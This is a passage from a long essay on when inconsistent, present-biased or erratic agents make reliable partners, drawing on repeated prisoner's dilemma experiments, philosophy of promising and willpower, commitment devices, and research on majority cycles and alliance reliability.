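|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/4 | 0.96 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
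| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/2 | 0.98 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule found by Yi and colleagues | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.97 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

Apology looks best here, but only because Nora knows when she has slipped and Paul sees her moves correctly. If she doesn't notice her slips, Paul has to forgive them.

The order of moves also affects which cooperative strategies are stable. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* examines strategies that depend only on the previous moves. When players take turns and sometimes make errors, every stable cooperative strategy of this kind has to randomise after mutual defection. Win-stay, lose-shift can be stable only when players move at the same time.

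### How people respond to slips

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) tested how people respond to partners whose moves sometimes differ from what they intended. They had 384 participants at a Harvard laboratory play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another. In most sessions, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Participants knew this rate and learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's final move, not the intended one. The benefit of cooperation was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times its cost.

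At the lowest ratio, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and participants cooperated in 32% of rounds over their last four games. At the higher ratios, where cooperation could also be an equilibrium, they cooperated in 49%, 61% and 59% of rounds. The experimenters also tried other error rates at the highest ratio.

| Benefit four times the cost | No errors | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
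| Cooperated, all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Kept cooperating after partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |

People were much more tolerant when they knew that a defection could be an accident, and many gave this as their reason. A simple calculation supports their reasoning. Suppose one partner in ten always intends to defect, the others always intend to cooperate, and one move in eight comes out as the opposite of what was intended. After a defection in the first round, there is a 44% chance that the partner is a defector. After a second defection in a row, the chance is 84%.

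Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that this tolerance also earned more points. With a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4 and an error rate of 1/8, tit-for-two-tats would earn 29.7 points a game against the strategies people were using, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat and 21.0 for constant defection. They still classified 23% of participants as constant defectors, who may never have learned that cooperating would earn them more because they almost never tried it. Nobody seemed to use win-stay, lose-shift, although it was an equilibrium at this ratio.

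Some participants reported cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping their partner would blame the defections on errors, but the estimates gave this strategy a share of at most 2%. The tolerant strategies had a weakness that nobody exploited. At a ratio of 4, a player who defected once at the start and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned 0.2% more than with any strategy in use. At a ratio of 2, the best exploitative strategy would have earned about 5% more. People might have found these strategies with more practice or higher stakes.

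Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

### Slips without a computer's help

People also make mistakes that no experimenter has imposed. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play against a computer and told them it used grim trigger. A quiz checked that they understood this, and the screen showed the computer's next move before they chose their own, which removed any doubt about how it would play. Given the experiment's payoffs, players would earn the most on average by cooperating in every round if the chance of another round was above 50%, and by defecting in every round if it was below.

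The three groups were 100 students, 149 Mechanical Turk workers, and another 101 students who played mostly longer games. Each person played 24 games, four at each of six continuation probabilities. Only 2% of the first group, 1% of the second and 3% of the third made the best choice every time.

Participants took the chance of another round into account. In the first group, cooperation in the opening round rose from about 10% when that chance was 10% to 76% when it was 70%. But just over half of the first two groups, and about 60% of the third, cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game. This could only lose them points, because the computer kept defecting once a participant had defected. Cooperation after defecting became less common with experience but never stopped completely.

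Many also cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently because they thought the game was about to end. They did this more often as they gained experience, although the chance of another round never changed. About three quarters of the third group did it at least once.

Duffy and colleagues print the moves of two students from this group. In one game, which had an 85% chance of continuing after each round and lasted 15 rounds, one student cooperated five times and then defected ten times. That earned 765 points, compared with 1,125 for cooperating throughout. The other student cooperated twice, defected three times, and then switched between the two with no clear pattern, earning 555.

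These students played against a computer, so the results don't show how they would treat a person, to whom they might feel some obligation. But the results make it hard to assume that a human partner's departures from an agreement are always considered decisions. They also suggest that players in experiments like the one at Harvard make slips of their own, in addition to those the experiment introduces.

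### Predictable and unpredictable partners

The first of these two students would be the easier partner. In the three long games at 85%, that student first defected in rounds six, six and seven. A partner who noticed this could arrange to settle accounts after round five. The second student's record would be much less useful for planning.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much such a plan can help. Suppose Nora defects in one round in ten. If Paul knows which round it will be, they can agree to both defect in that round and cooperate in the other nine. Each then averages 0.9 points, and Paul can treat any other defection as a breach. If her defections come at random and he ignores them all, he averages 0.8 and has no defence if she starts defecting on purpose.

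A stable preference cycle is predictable in the same way. Bo, from the earlier sections, always takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. Suppose Ann needs B from a partner. Gwen prefers B to everything else but picks the wrong option 10% of the time, so she chooses B 90% of the time whatever the alternative. Bo chooses B every time if C is the only alternative, but never if someone offers him A. His reliability depends almost entirely on the alternatives, so he is the better partner for Ann only if she can control them.

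Ann can protect herself from Gwen's slips by relying on more people. If she has ten partners like Gwen who slip independently, there is a 99% chance that at least seven deliver. Ten partners like Bo would all leave if someone offered them A. For a buyer who can spread the work, random failures may therefore be much less dangerous than predictable ones with a common cause.

Knowing what a partner will do helps only those who act on it. Duffy and colleagues' participants had a perfectly predictable partner, but most of the third group would have earned more by cooperating in every round.

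### When a partner is both erratic and present-biased

Slips call for forgiveness, but forgiveness weakens the threat that keeps a present-biased partner cooperating. If Omar uses generous tit-for-tat with Lena, a defection costs her 2βδ(1 − g) from the next round. He can therefore forgive with a probability of at most

g = 1 − 1/(2βδ).

At δ = 0.9, this is 0.44 for a consistent player, 0.31 if β is 0.8, and 0.07 if β is 0.6. If β is 1/2 or less, even ordinary tit-for-tat fails. Apology doesn't help, because the loss it brings also comes in the next round, and Lena gives that loss too little weight.

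Omar can use a punishment that eventually ends, but it must last longer than the four rounds of mutual defection that deter Lena at β = 1/3 and δ = 0.9 when neither of them slips. If each slips 1% of the time and any defection triggers the punishment, deterring her takes five rounds, because slips make continued cooperation less valuable and so give her less to lose. They then average about 0.9 points a round, far more than grim trigger would give them in the long run.

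If one move in eight goes wrong, as in the Harvard experiment, no length of punishment deters her, though three rounds would still deter a consistent player with the same δ. At that error rate, Omar would do better to prevent slips than to look for a better way to punish them. For example, he and she could both confirm each move before it counts.

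## How an agent in conflict with itself can keep a promise

Omar can design a punishment that keeps Lena cooperating, but he would need it less if she could keep an agreement by her own effort. One philosophical argument implies that she can't, and even that an agent as divided as she is can't properly make a promise. A promise is meant to bind one's future self. If Lena can't get herself to carry out a plan she made for her own benefit, it is hard to see how telling Omar about the plan would help.

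Korsgaard (2007), in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, quotes Kant's claim that people can recognise an obligation to others only if they also put themselves under that obligation. Suppose Omar demands something of Lena and expects her to accept the demand as a reason, not just give in out of fear. On Korsgaard's account, he must assume that she can require it of herself.

This doesn't yet disqualify Lena. Omar only has to assume that she can put herself under an obligation, even if she doesn't always meet it. On 1 May she may know that she ought to do the job she promised and still put it off. Disqualifying her would require the stronger claim that someone so divided isn't enough of an agent to obligate herself at all. Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) comes close to that claim.

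### Korsgaard's argument

An action, as Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, describes it, must come from the person as a whole and not from some force at work in the person. Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, explains the idea with a political comparison. If a Canadian pundit demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, that is one man's opinion. If the foreign minister demands it, Canada does, because its constitution authorises the minister to speak for the country. Korsgaard thinks a person needs an inner constitution too, in which desires make proposals and reason gives the final assent. The rest of her argument runs roughly as follows:

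- To act, people must identify with a general principle for choosing among their desires. Someone who wills each act for that one occasion only is a heap of impulses, not an agent.
- Some principles unify a person better than others, and a badly unified person acts defectively.
- To be unified over time, people must treat the reasons of their past and future selves as reasons for them now.
- Nobody can limit this treatment to their own selves, so everyone must extend it to other people.

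If this is right, a person who can't keep her commitments to herself also lacks what she needs to keep her commitments to others.

Garnett challenges the claim about general principles with an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A mother concludes that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption, but when she has to sign the papers, she sides with her desire to keep the child. She has no view about what other mothers should do, or about what she would do with another child. Korsgaard thinks that someone like this could identify herself only as the one acting on the desire she is acting on, which is an empty thought. Garnett replies that the mother can recognise her desire as one of a familiar type without wanting to act on others of that type, just as a child can want his own blanket and no other. It seems odd to deny that keeping the child is something she does.

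Even if Korsgaard is right here, the requirement excludes hardly any of the agents in the earlier sections. Bo and Lena both follow a general rule: Bo always takes whichever of two options he prefers, and Lena always gives the present the same extra weight. Only someone whose choices had no pattern would be a heap of impulses, and even Gwen's choices have one, since she picks the right option 90% of the time.

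Korsgaard's example of a badly unified person is Jeremy, a student who sits down to revise for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk, sees an interesting book in a shop window, and on his way to look at it meets his friend Neil, who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without having the beer and can't study. Garnett points out that Jeremy follows a principle all evening, which is to act on his strongest desire. He lacks a commitment to any particular aim. But Korsgaard can't say that this lack disunites him, because she ranks the tyrant, who pursues one aim without distraction, as even less unified. Garnett adds that a just person could have the same evening if the book were a rare present for his father and he hoped to win Neil's affection.

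Neil would still be unwise to rely on Jeremy for a lift home, but he can work that out from Jeremy's principle without deciding whether Jeremy is fully an agent.

Korsgaard's case of disunity over time comes from Derek Parfit. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, plans to give the estates he will inherit to the peasants, but expects to become more conservative. He signs a contract to give the land away that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. Korsgaard thinks he fails as an agent, because he treats his later reasons as obstacles and so is at war with himself. Garnett objects that a thoroughly good person who had evidence that they would become morally worse might have a duty to do the same. The peasants have a simpler reason to disagree with Korsgaard, which is that the nobleman is a reliable partner because he planned for his own disunity.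 They get the land as long as his wife keeps her word.

Walden (2018), in *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, examines the last step, from oneself to others. Korsgaard starts from joint action, where two people who arrange to meet must each treat the other's reasons as their own, and if either fails to turn up, both have failed. People could avoid this requirement by staying out of joint projects, or by leaving a project whenever leaving benefited them. Korsgaard replies that everyone has to act jointly with their own later self, and that nobody can restrict the requirement to themselves, because actions determine who "oneself" is.

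Walden compares this to homesteaders on a prairie without property lines. A settler can say she would rather work only on her own house, even though she has barely begun it. Even if there is no sharp line around the people someone must treat this way, some people can still be clearly outside the group, just as a man with 250,000 hairs isn't bald even though no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. If Walden is right, a person could be perfectly unified and respect nobody else.

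David Velleman argues that dealing honestly with others helps make an agent stable within herself. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (Hinchman 2010) sets out his argument using the case of someone who promises to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma but intends to defect. Suppose she imagines how her strategy looks to her partner. If he sees through it, she should give it up. But if he sees that she has given it up, it might work after all, so she should take it up again, and so on without end. Velleman concludes that she would understand herself better if she were honest. Hinchman replies that a liar can be at peace with herself, because she only has to imagine explaining the scheme to an accomplice, who would have no trouble following it.

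An agent seems able to keep a promise without inner unity, as the nobleman shows, and unity doesn't seem to guarantee that an agent will keep one, as the liar shows. Korsgaard argues in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* that people's reasons for regarding themselves as the same agent over time are practical, not metaphysical. On this more encouraging view, divided people like Lena could work towards unity.

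The argument that opened this section also does not account for a difference between plans and promises. *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions a legal maxim, cited by Rousseau, that nobody is bound by commitments to themselves. One natural explanation is that people can always release themselves from such commitments. But only Omar can release Lena from her promise to him. The nobleman relied on this kind of restriction when he gave his wife the power to revoke the contract.

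The main theories of why promises bind also don't require the promiser to be free of inner conflict. Liberman (2020) sorts them into three groups. Conventionalists such as Hume and Rawls appeal to the promiser's reputation, or to the unfairness of free-riding on a useful practice. T. M. Scanlon appeals to the expectations that the promiser has raised. Others think people can create an obligation just by communicating that they intend to. Lena can lose a reputation, free-ride and raise expectations as well as anyone else. She therefore has reasons to keep her word, though it is doubtful whether she will act on them.

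### Following a plan against a present preference

Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), distinguished three ways to deal with a foreseeable change of preference. Lena's job from the section on present bias takes four hours on 1 May or five on 15 May. If she is myopic, she promises to do it on 1 May and then puts it off. If she is sophisticated, she predicts this and promises it only for 15 May. If she is resolute, she promises it for 1 May and does it then, because that was the plan. The resolute Lena spends an hour less on the job than the other two, and her colleague gets it two weeks earlier.

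David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) applies a similar idea to the prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate, even though it would score more by defecting, while a straightforward maximiser defects whenever that would score more. With the payoffs used so far, if everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers would each score 1 point when they met each other, and straightforward maximisers would always score 0.

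People read each other imperfectly. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers, two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability p, and a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one with probability q. In all other cases both players defect. A constrained maximiser then earns p/2 − q/2 on average, and a straightforward one earns q. Constrained maximisers therefore do better only if p is more than three times q.

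Gauthier's test of character works only on people whose intentions last. Lena intends to keep her promises when she makes them, so even someone who could read her mind perfectly at that moment could wrongly expect her to keep them.

Many philosophers object that following such a plan is irrational when the moment comes. On 1 May, Lena has two options and prefers one of them, so choosing the other because she earlier decided to seems like rule worship. Parfit granted that having such a disposition may be beneficial, but he denied that this makes it rational to act on it. Similarly, a pill that made someone temporarily irrational could be worth taking, but the actions it caused would still be irrational.

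Gauthier later proposed that agents decide whether to carry out a plan by asking, when the time comes, whether doing so leaves them better off than if they had never adopted it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose promise secured the other's cooperation gets 1 by keeping the promise and would have got 0 without making it, so keeping it is rational. Carrying out a failed threat is irrational, because it leaves the agent worse off than if they had never made the threat.

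Lena doesn't automatically pass this test. On 1 May, the five later hours count as only 1⅔, so keeping her promise leaves her worse off by the equivalent of two hours and 20 minutes. If her colleague gave her something worth more than that in return, she should keep her promise. If she made it as a favour, she doesn't have to keep it under Gauthier's test.

Michael Bratman offers a more modest defence, based on what intentions are for. People have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. An intention settles a matter so that they can plan around it, which they couldn't do if they reopened the matter at every change of mood. Bratman adds a no-regret condition, under which an agent has reason to stick with an intention through a temptation if, at the end, they will be glad they did and would have regretted giving in. By June, Lena will presumably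 be glad that she spent four hours on the job rather than five.

This condition explains why it seems sensible to resist some changes of preference and odd to resist others. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make them ill for a day. They get the money before the afternoon, whether or not they go on to drink. Anyone who then drank the toxin would regret it. On Bratman's view, they therefore have no reason to drink it, and if they can foresee that, they can't form the intention.

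A single prisoner's dilemma is more like the toxin than the job. If Omar has already cooperated, Lena gets 2 by defecting and 1 by keeping her promise, so on those payoffs alone she will never be glad that she kept it. The no-regret condition supports resisting a temptation to harm her own plans, but not a temptation to cheat Omar, unless she would feel bad about cheating.

It gives Bo even less support. If he sticks with B, he will later wish he had taken A. He could still be resolute and refuse every trade, but each refusal would go against his present preference, and no later preference would favor his having refused. An agent with incomplete preferences can keep to the plan more easily, because doing so need not go against any of them.

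Hinchman argues that Bratman's condition leaves out the agent's trust in itself. On his account, people who commit themselves rely on a later self who will look back, after the action, on how it fit with the intention. This later self needn't share a principle with the self who acts, though Korsgaard requires it to. But Lena still needs some reason to think that she will follow through.

### Willpower as a bargain

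The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that an agent in conflict with itself has a reason to keep a promise because temptations recur. He models people as valuing a reward at its amount divided by one plus the delay. An immediate reward of 6 is worth 6, and a reward of 10 after one period is worth 5, so a person takes the 6. Three periods earlier, the same rewards were worth 1.5 and 2, so the person preferred the larger one.

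Now suppose the same choice comes up every three periods, and the person decides once for the whole series. The table shows each policy's value at the time of the first choice.

| Choices decided together | Always take 6 | Always wait for 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 7.50 | 7.00 |
| 3 | 8.36 | 8.25 |
| 4 | 8.96 | 9.16 |

The present self loses one point by waiting but gains on every later choice, because those choices are still far enough away for the larger reward to look better. With four or more choices, the gains outweigh the loss. Ainslie regards willpower as a bargain of this kind among successive selves, in which each resists its own temptation so that the others will resist theirs.

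How well this works depends on how often the temptation returns. Lena, with β = 1/3 and δ = 0.9, values 6 points now at 6 and 10 points in the next period at 3, so by waiting she gives up 3 points of present value. If the choice recurs every three periods, the later gains together are worth about 2.7 to her, so no number of choices is enough to make waiting better. If it recurs every period, waiting is better when there are at least five choices. An agreement with frequent small duties may therefore suit her better than one with occasional large ones.

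The bargain is weak because Lena's present self would do best by taking the 6 today and leaving the later selves to wait for the 10. For her to resist, today's choice has to affect the later ones. According to the forum post *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, Ainslie's answer is that people predict their own behaviour from their record. If Lena gives in today, she will expect to give in next time, and a self that expects the others to break the bargain has no reason to keep it.

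*Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004), by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, presents an economic model of how people keep promises to themselves. The people in the model don't know how strong their willpower is. They remember what they did better than why they did it, so they have to infer their willpower from their past actions, as a stranger would. Even a lapse that does little direct harm then hurts them, because it lowers their confidence in their willpower.

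Suppose Lena thinks she is equally likely to be strong-willed, and resist 90% of temptations, or weak-willed, and resist 40%. After resisting three times, she can be 92% sure that she is strong. One lapse then lowers this to 66%. If she takes on difficult promises only when she is at least 70% sure, she will turn down the next one. Knowing this gives her a reason to resist even if she is weak. She could also excuse the lapse, perhaps because she was ill that day, and keep her 92%, but if she excused every lapse, she could no longer use her record to judge whether she is strong.

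Fear of damaging this reputation can also make people too strict. Bénabou and Tirole use it to explain miserliness and workaholism. People stick to a rule long after it has stopped helping them because they dread what an exception would reveal about them. A partner may find such people reliable in ordinary conditions but maddening when an agreement needs adjusting.

The post summarises a model by De Font Reaulx (2025), which applies the idea to a single person's day and night selves. The day self makes plans that the night self has to carry out, and the night self does so to build a reputation with the day self. The post points out that the model needs the same two selves to meet repeatedly, although each round is supposed to be a different day.

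Self-prediction can also work against a person. In one of the post's examples, Dean thinks of himself as hard-working and stays up late every night. He would get more done if he went to bed early, but he doesn't believe he would work hard the next day even if rested, so he sees no point in resting. He never tests this belief because he never goes to bed early.

The post shows that an agent can get stuck like this even if its preferences never change. Each of its successive selves cares about the same total reward and does the best it can, given what it expects later selves to do. Suppose an agent can earn 0, 1 or 2 points a day and has a discount factor of 0.9. Each self earns 1 as long as every earlier self did, and believes that any departure, even to 2, will lead all later selves to earn 0. Continuing is worth 10 points and departing is worth at most 2, so nobody departs, although earning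 2 every day would be worth 20.

This trap depends on an implausible threat, since a self acting after a departure would have no reason to settle for 0. The post acknowledges this and suggests that an agent might carry out such threats if distrust of itself had become part of its identity. Present bias creates a more believable trap, as in the earlier example where a sophisticated Lena defects now because she expects to defect in the next round.

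For the same reason, Omar has some influence over whether Lena trusts herself. If he stops dealing with her after one lapse, he takes away her chances to rebuild her record. If he starts with small duties that come up often, she may collect enough successes to attempt a larger one. But the duties need to involve some temptation, because otherwise fulfilling them gives her no evidence that she can resist it.

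### Deposits, penalties and restricted options

Until Lena can trust herself, she and Omar can rely on external support. The economist Robert Strotz suggested in 1955 that people who expect their preferences to change can alter what their later selves will gain or lose. The post's example is a person who sets several alarm clocks and makes them hard to turn off. Strotz also suggested choosing only plans that one's later selves will follow, as the sophisticated Lena does when she promises 15 May. Which kind of support works depends on the kind of inconsistency.

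| | Deposit or penalty | Fewer options | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference cycle | Works if it exceeds what the agent would pay to swap | Works if it removes whatever the agent prefers to the promised option | Can veto swaps |
| Incomplete preferences | May need to be large, since small sums don't close a gap | Works if it removes the option the agent can't rank | Can choose where the agent has no preference |
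| Present bias | Works best if it falls due at the moment of temptation | Works if the agent agrees to it in advance | Can hold the power to release the agent |
| Erratic choice | Mostly just compensates the partner | Removes the chance to slip | Can check each move or make it for the agent |

A penalty for putting off the job has to be much larger if Lena pays it later. If she pays on 1 May, as soon as she puts off the job, the penalty works if it is worth more to her than two hours and 20 minutes of effort. If she pays on 15 May, it has to be worth more than seven hours, because she divides it by three like every other future burden.

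Present-biased agents have one advantage over the others in that they may want the help. If Lena foresees the temptation, she will gladly agree to the penalty on 1 April. Bo would resist giving up access to A while he holds B, because he wants A. Gwen might agree to anything that prevents slips, but fining her won't do much good if she slips through inattention. A standing order at a bank is better for her than a late fee.

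If Lena is naive about her bias, someone else can write a contract that exploits it. Suppose a client offers her a small bonus for signing a contract with a late fee, due on 15 May and worth six hours of her effort. She compares four hours of work on 1 May with five hours on 15 May plus the fee, concludes that she will never pay it, and signs. On 1 May, the later work and the fee together count as only 11/3, or about 3.7 hours, which is less than four, so she puts off the job and ends up paying the fee. A fee worth eight hours would have been large enough to make her deliver on 1 May.

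Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler studied this kind of exploitation in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents* (2006). In their model, a monopolist deals with customers whose tastes will change and who differ in how likely they think this is. The monopolist can't tell them apart, so it offers a menu of contracts and lets them sort themselves. The more sophisticated customers choose a contract that commits them. The more naive ones, who predict their own behaviour less accurately than the monopolist does, choose a contract that looks good only if their tastes stay the same and costs them a lot of money when their tastes change. In effect, the monopolist and the customer are betting on what the customer will do.

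Lena can partly protect herself by asking whether each penalty would stop her if the deadline were today. Omar should ask the same question if he wants the job done, though a client who hopes to collect the fee would prefer that Lena not ask it.

### Whether people trust self-control

People seem to take a partner's self-control into account even without a theory of it. *If You Are Able to Control Yourself, I Will Trust You* (Righetti and Finkenauer, 2011) reports four experiments on strangers and people in established relationships. Participants detected another person's general level of self-control in the first two experiments, and noticed when it was temporarily depleted in the other two. The more self-control they perceived, the more trustworthy they judged the person to be. Finkenauer's explanation, in *Trust in relationships*, is that people who can restrain their impulses are often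 better able to keep their promises.

The results about general self-control are easier to accept than those about depletion. Depletion is supposed to happen when one act of self-control leaves a person with less for the next. Wenzel, Rowland and colleagues (2019), in *Let There Be Variance*, note that replication problems have raised doubts about whether it exists. In a laboratory study of 187 people and a study of 125 people in daily life, they looked for circumstances or personality traits that might explain when it appears. If depletion is weak or rare, it isn't clear what the participants in the last two experiments were detecting.

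All four experiments also concern whom people trust, not who is trustworthy. Self-control helps people carry out their plans, including plans to cheat, and the liar with the imaginary accomplice needs a good deal of it to keep up the story. By contrast, Righetti, Finkenauer and Finkel (2013), in *Low Self-Control Promotes the Willingness to Sacrifice in Close Relationships*, report that less self-control makes people more willing to give something up for a partner. That makes sense if people in close relationships have a first impulse to help and need restraint to think of their own interests. Lena's impulses work against Omar because her payoffs reward defection. If they were close friends and she wanted to help him as soon as he asked, her present bias might make her act sooner.

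## Groups with cyclic majorities as treaty partners

Like a person, a state that signs a treaty can be divided, but its conflict is between different people, each of whom may have consistent preferences. Majority voting can still give the state a preference cycle, in which it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Suppose a parliament has three parties of equal size and must choose between a defence pact with a neighbouring country, an agreement only to consult that neighbour in a crisis, and neutrality.

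| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Pact | Consultation | Neutrality |
| Green | Consultation | Neutrality | Pact |
| Blue | Neutrality | Pact | Consultation |

Blue's first choice is neutrality, but it prefers the pact to consultation because it thinks a vague promise provokes enemies without deterring them. Red and Blue prefer the pact to consultation, Red and Green prefer consultation to neutrality, and Green and Blue prefer neutrality to the pact.

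The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in the eighteenth century. According to *Debates Surrounding Social Choice* (Patty and Penn, 2015), his contemporaries took little notice, and Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow each rediscovered his ideas in the mid-twentieth century. This parliament has no Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others.

Arrow asked whether any other voting rule would do better than majority rule. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options, whatever those rankings are, into a complete and transitive ranking for the group. He required that the group prefer one option to another if everyone does, and that its ranking of any two options depend only on how people rank those two. He proved that every rule meeting these conditions makes one person a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

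Not every group has cycles. Schwartz, in *Cycles and Social Choice*, points out that Arrow's assumptions don't imply that cycles ever exist, although slightly stronger assumptions do. For example, a rule that requires unanimity never produces a cycle. If only Red and Green voted under this rule, they would collectively prefer consultation to neutrality but have no preference between the pact and either of the other options. Their collective preferences would be intransitive but acyclic.

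In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) weaken Arrow's last requirement and show that only one voting method satisfies the weaker version together with five other axioms. This method disregards the narrowest victory in each cycle. If Red had 40% of the seats, Green 35% and Blue 25%, the narrowest victory would be the 60% to 40% vote for neutrality over the pact, so the pact would stand. But 60% of the members would still want to leave it, and they would do so if an ordinary vote were enough.

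### Why cycles raised doubts about democracies

People distrusted democracies as partners long before anyone described cyclic majorities. *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations* (Gaubatz 1996) begins with Thucydides' account of the oligarchs who took power in Athens and told the Spartan king that he could deal with them more easily than with the "inconstant commons". Machiavelli, however, thought republics kept their agreements far better than princes did.

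Cyclic majorities can make a commitment fail even when nobody has changed their mind, which adds to the traditional worry about shifts in public opinion. Whatever policy the parliament adopts, two of the three parties want to replace it with another. A hostile power could isolate the neighbour by having a friend in parliament call a vote between the pact and neutrality, without bribing or persuading anyone.

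How much this matters depends on how common cycles are. If three voters each pick a ranking of three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (about 6%) produce a cycle. The probability is about 9% for a large electorate and rises with the number of options.

Real preferences are less random than this. The three policies lie along a line from neutrality through consultation to the pact, and people usually like a policy less the further it is from their favourite. Black showed that majorities don't cycle when everyone's preferences have this shape. Blue's preferences don't have it, because Blue ranks consultation, the middle policy, last. If Blue ranked consultation second, consultation would beat both of the other policies.

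The political scientist William Riker argued that majority cycles occur regularly, and Gerry Mackie later disputed this. Grofman gives many reasons to expect stable majorities and says that we do observe stability. Ingham (2013) thinks that Mackie greatly overstated the case against Riker, and finds no solid evidence that deliberation prevents cycles. Cycles are also hard to detect when policy is stable, because a cycle has no effect if nobody calls the vote that would reveal it.

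### Two ways to measure an ally's reliability

Gaubatz argued that cycles are not peculiar to democracies, since a junta also has to combine its members' preferences. He then compared how long military alliances last and found that those between democracies had lasted longer than both those between non-democracies and those between a democracy and a non-democracy. This result would be surprising if cycles regularly destroyed democratic commitments. But a democracy's alliances lasted longer only when its partner was also a democracy, so the explanation may lie partly in what the two had in common, such as an enemy.

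Bennett's *Testing Alternative Models of Alliance Duration, 1816-1984* examined 207 alliances using a hazard model, which estimates the risk that an alliance will end at a given time if it has lasted until then. Domestic politics affected duration much as expected. But alliances seemed to become more likely to dissolve the longer they lasted, so a partner shouldn't assume that an alliance is firm just because it is old.

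In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) object to judging allies' reliability by how long their alliances last. States sign alliances to make their promises more credible, so those whose informal promises are least credible have the most to gain from signing. Democracies may form durable alliances because they need them more. Gartzke and Gleditsch therefore tested whether states intervened on behalf of their allies, and the results suggest that democracies are less reliable.

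Both findings could be correct. Suppose one state keeps an alliance for 40 years and then stays out of its ally's only war. Another joins its ally's war in the fifth year, and the two end the alliance after they win. The first state has the better record on duration and the second on intervention. In the grain merchant example from the first section, duration is like the nine ordinary years of deliveries, and intervention is closer to the year when the buyer needed the contract.

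How often allies intervene is also a flawed measure of their reliability. Enemies prefer to attack states whose allies look doubtful, so the data mostly leave out the alliances that worked best as deterrents. Suppose that 80 of 100 alliances are firm and 20 are doubtful, and that firm allies would always fight while doubtful ones would fight half the time. An alliance picked at random has a 90% chance of holding. But if enemies test 2 of the firm alliances and 10 of the doubtful ones, about 7 of the 12 allies fight, or 58%.

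An ally that stays out of a war may also have kept its promise. *Careful Commitments* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2015) reports that 32% of the alliances signed between 1815 and 2003 that required military coordination against an adversary included only promises to consult. Of the defence pacts, 45% applied only in specified circumstances. The United States, for example, limited its military obligations under the Southeast Asian treaty of the 1950s to communist aggression, so it didn't have to help Pakistan in a war against India.

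Chiba and colleagues found that alliances among democracies were more likely to promise only consultation, and that their defence pacts were more likely to set conditions. They explain that democratic leaders expect serious political damage at home if they break a promise, so they make promises they expect to keep. They also list several earlier studies, including one by Leeds, in which democratic leaders violated fewer commitments. Democracies may have this better record partly because they promise less. A partner who wants help in any war might do better with a less scrupulous ally that promises more, if that ally helps often enough.

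Democracies may also have fewer opportunities to break their promises. A democracy with peaceful neighbours may be as willing to abandon an ally as an autocracy with hostile ones, but it will face the choice less often. In *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, Gibler and Nieman used a statistical model that allows for two underlying populations of cases. Once they also modelled how states develop, they found that democracies were no more reliable than other states. Alliances formed during conflicts were especially unreliable.

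Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, conclude from a later article that reliability depends on strategic circumstances and opportunities to renege, not on domestic institutions. They note that after Russia invaded Ukraine, Poland raised its military budget by 60% and asked to host US nuclear weapons, although President Biden had promised to defend all NATO territory. This suggests Poland doubted the promise, but a country with a dangerous neighbour might rearm even if it trusted its allies completely.

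On balance, the evidence gives a partner little reason to prefer or avoid democracies as such. Studies find effects in opposite directions, and much of the difference seems to come from what they measure and compare.

### Separating cycles from other causes

None of these studies measured majority cycles. Finding a cycle requires knowing how legislators or voters rank at least three policies, but these studies compare types of government. Democracies differ from other states in many ways that affect their promises, and at least three of these differences could lead to a broken treaty.

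| Cause | What changes after signing | Likely sign |
|---|---|---|
| Majority cycle | Which options come to a vote | The same legislature reverses its decision, though no member has changed their ranking |
| Turnover of leaders | Who holds office | The breach follows a change of government |
| Organised interests | Which groups find it worthwhile to lobby | A small group gains from the breach, and most voters don't follow the issue |

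Gartzke and Gleditsch attribute their result to turnover and organised interests. Voters need time to follow foreign policy, which gives organised groups an advantage, and each new government has different supporters to reward. A democracy could break promises for these reasons even if it always had a Condorcet winner, so their finding doesn't show that cycles are harmful. Gaubatz's finding doesn't rule out harm from cycles either, since other features of democracies could outweigh it.

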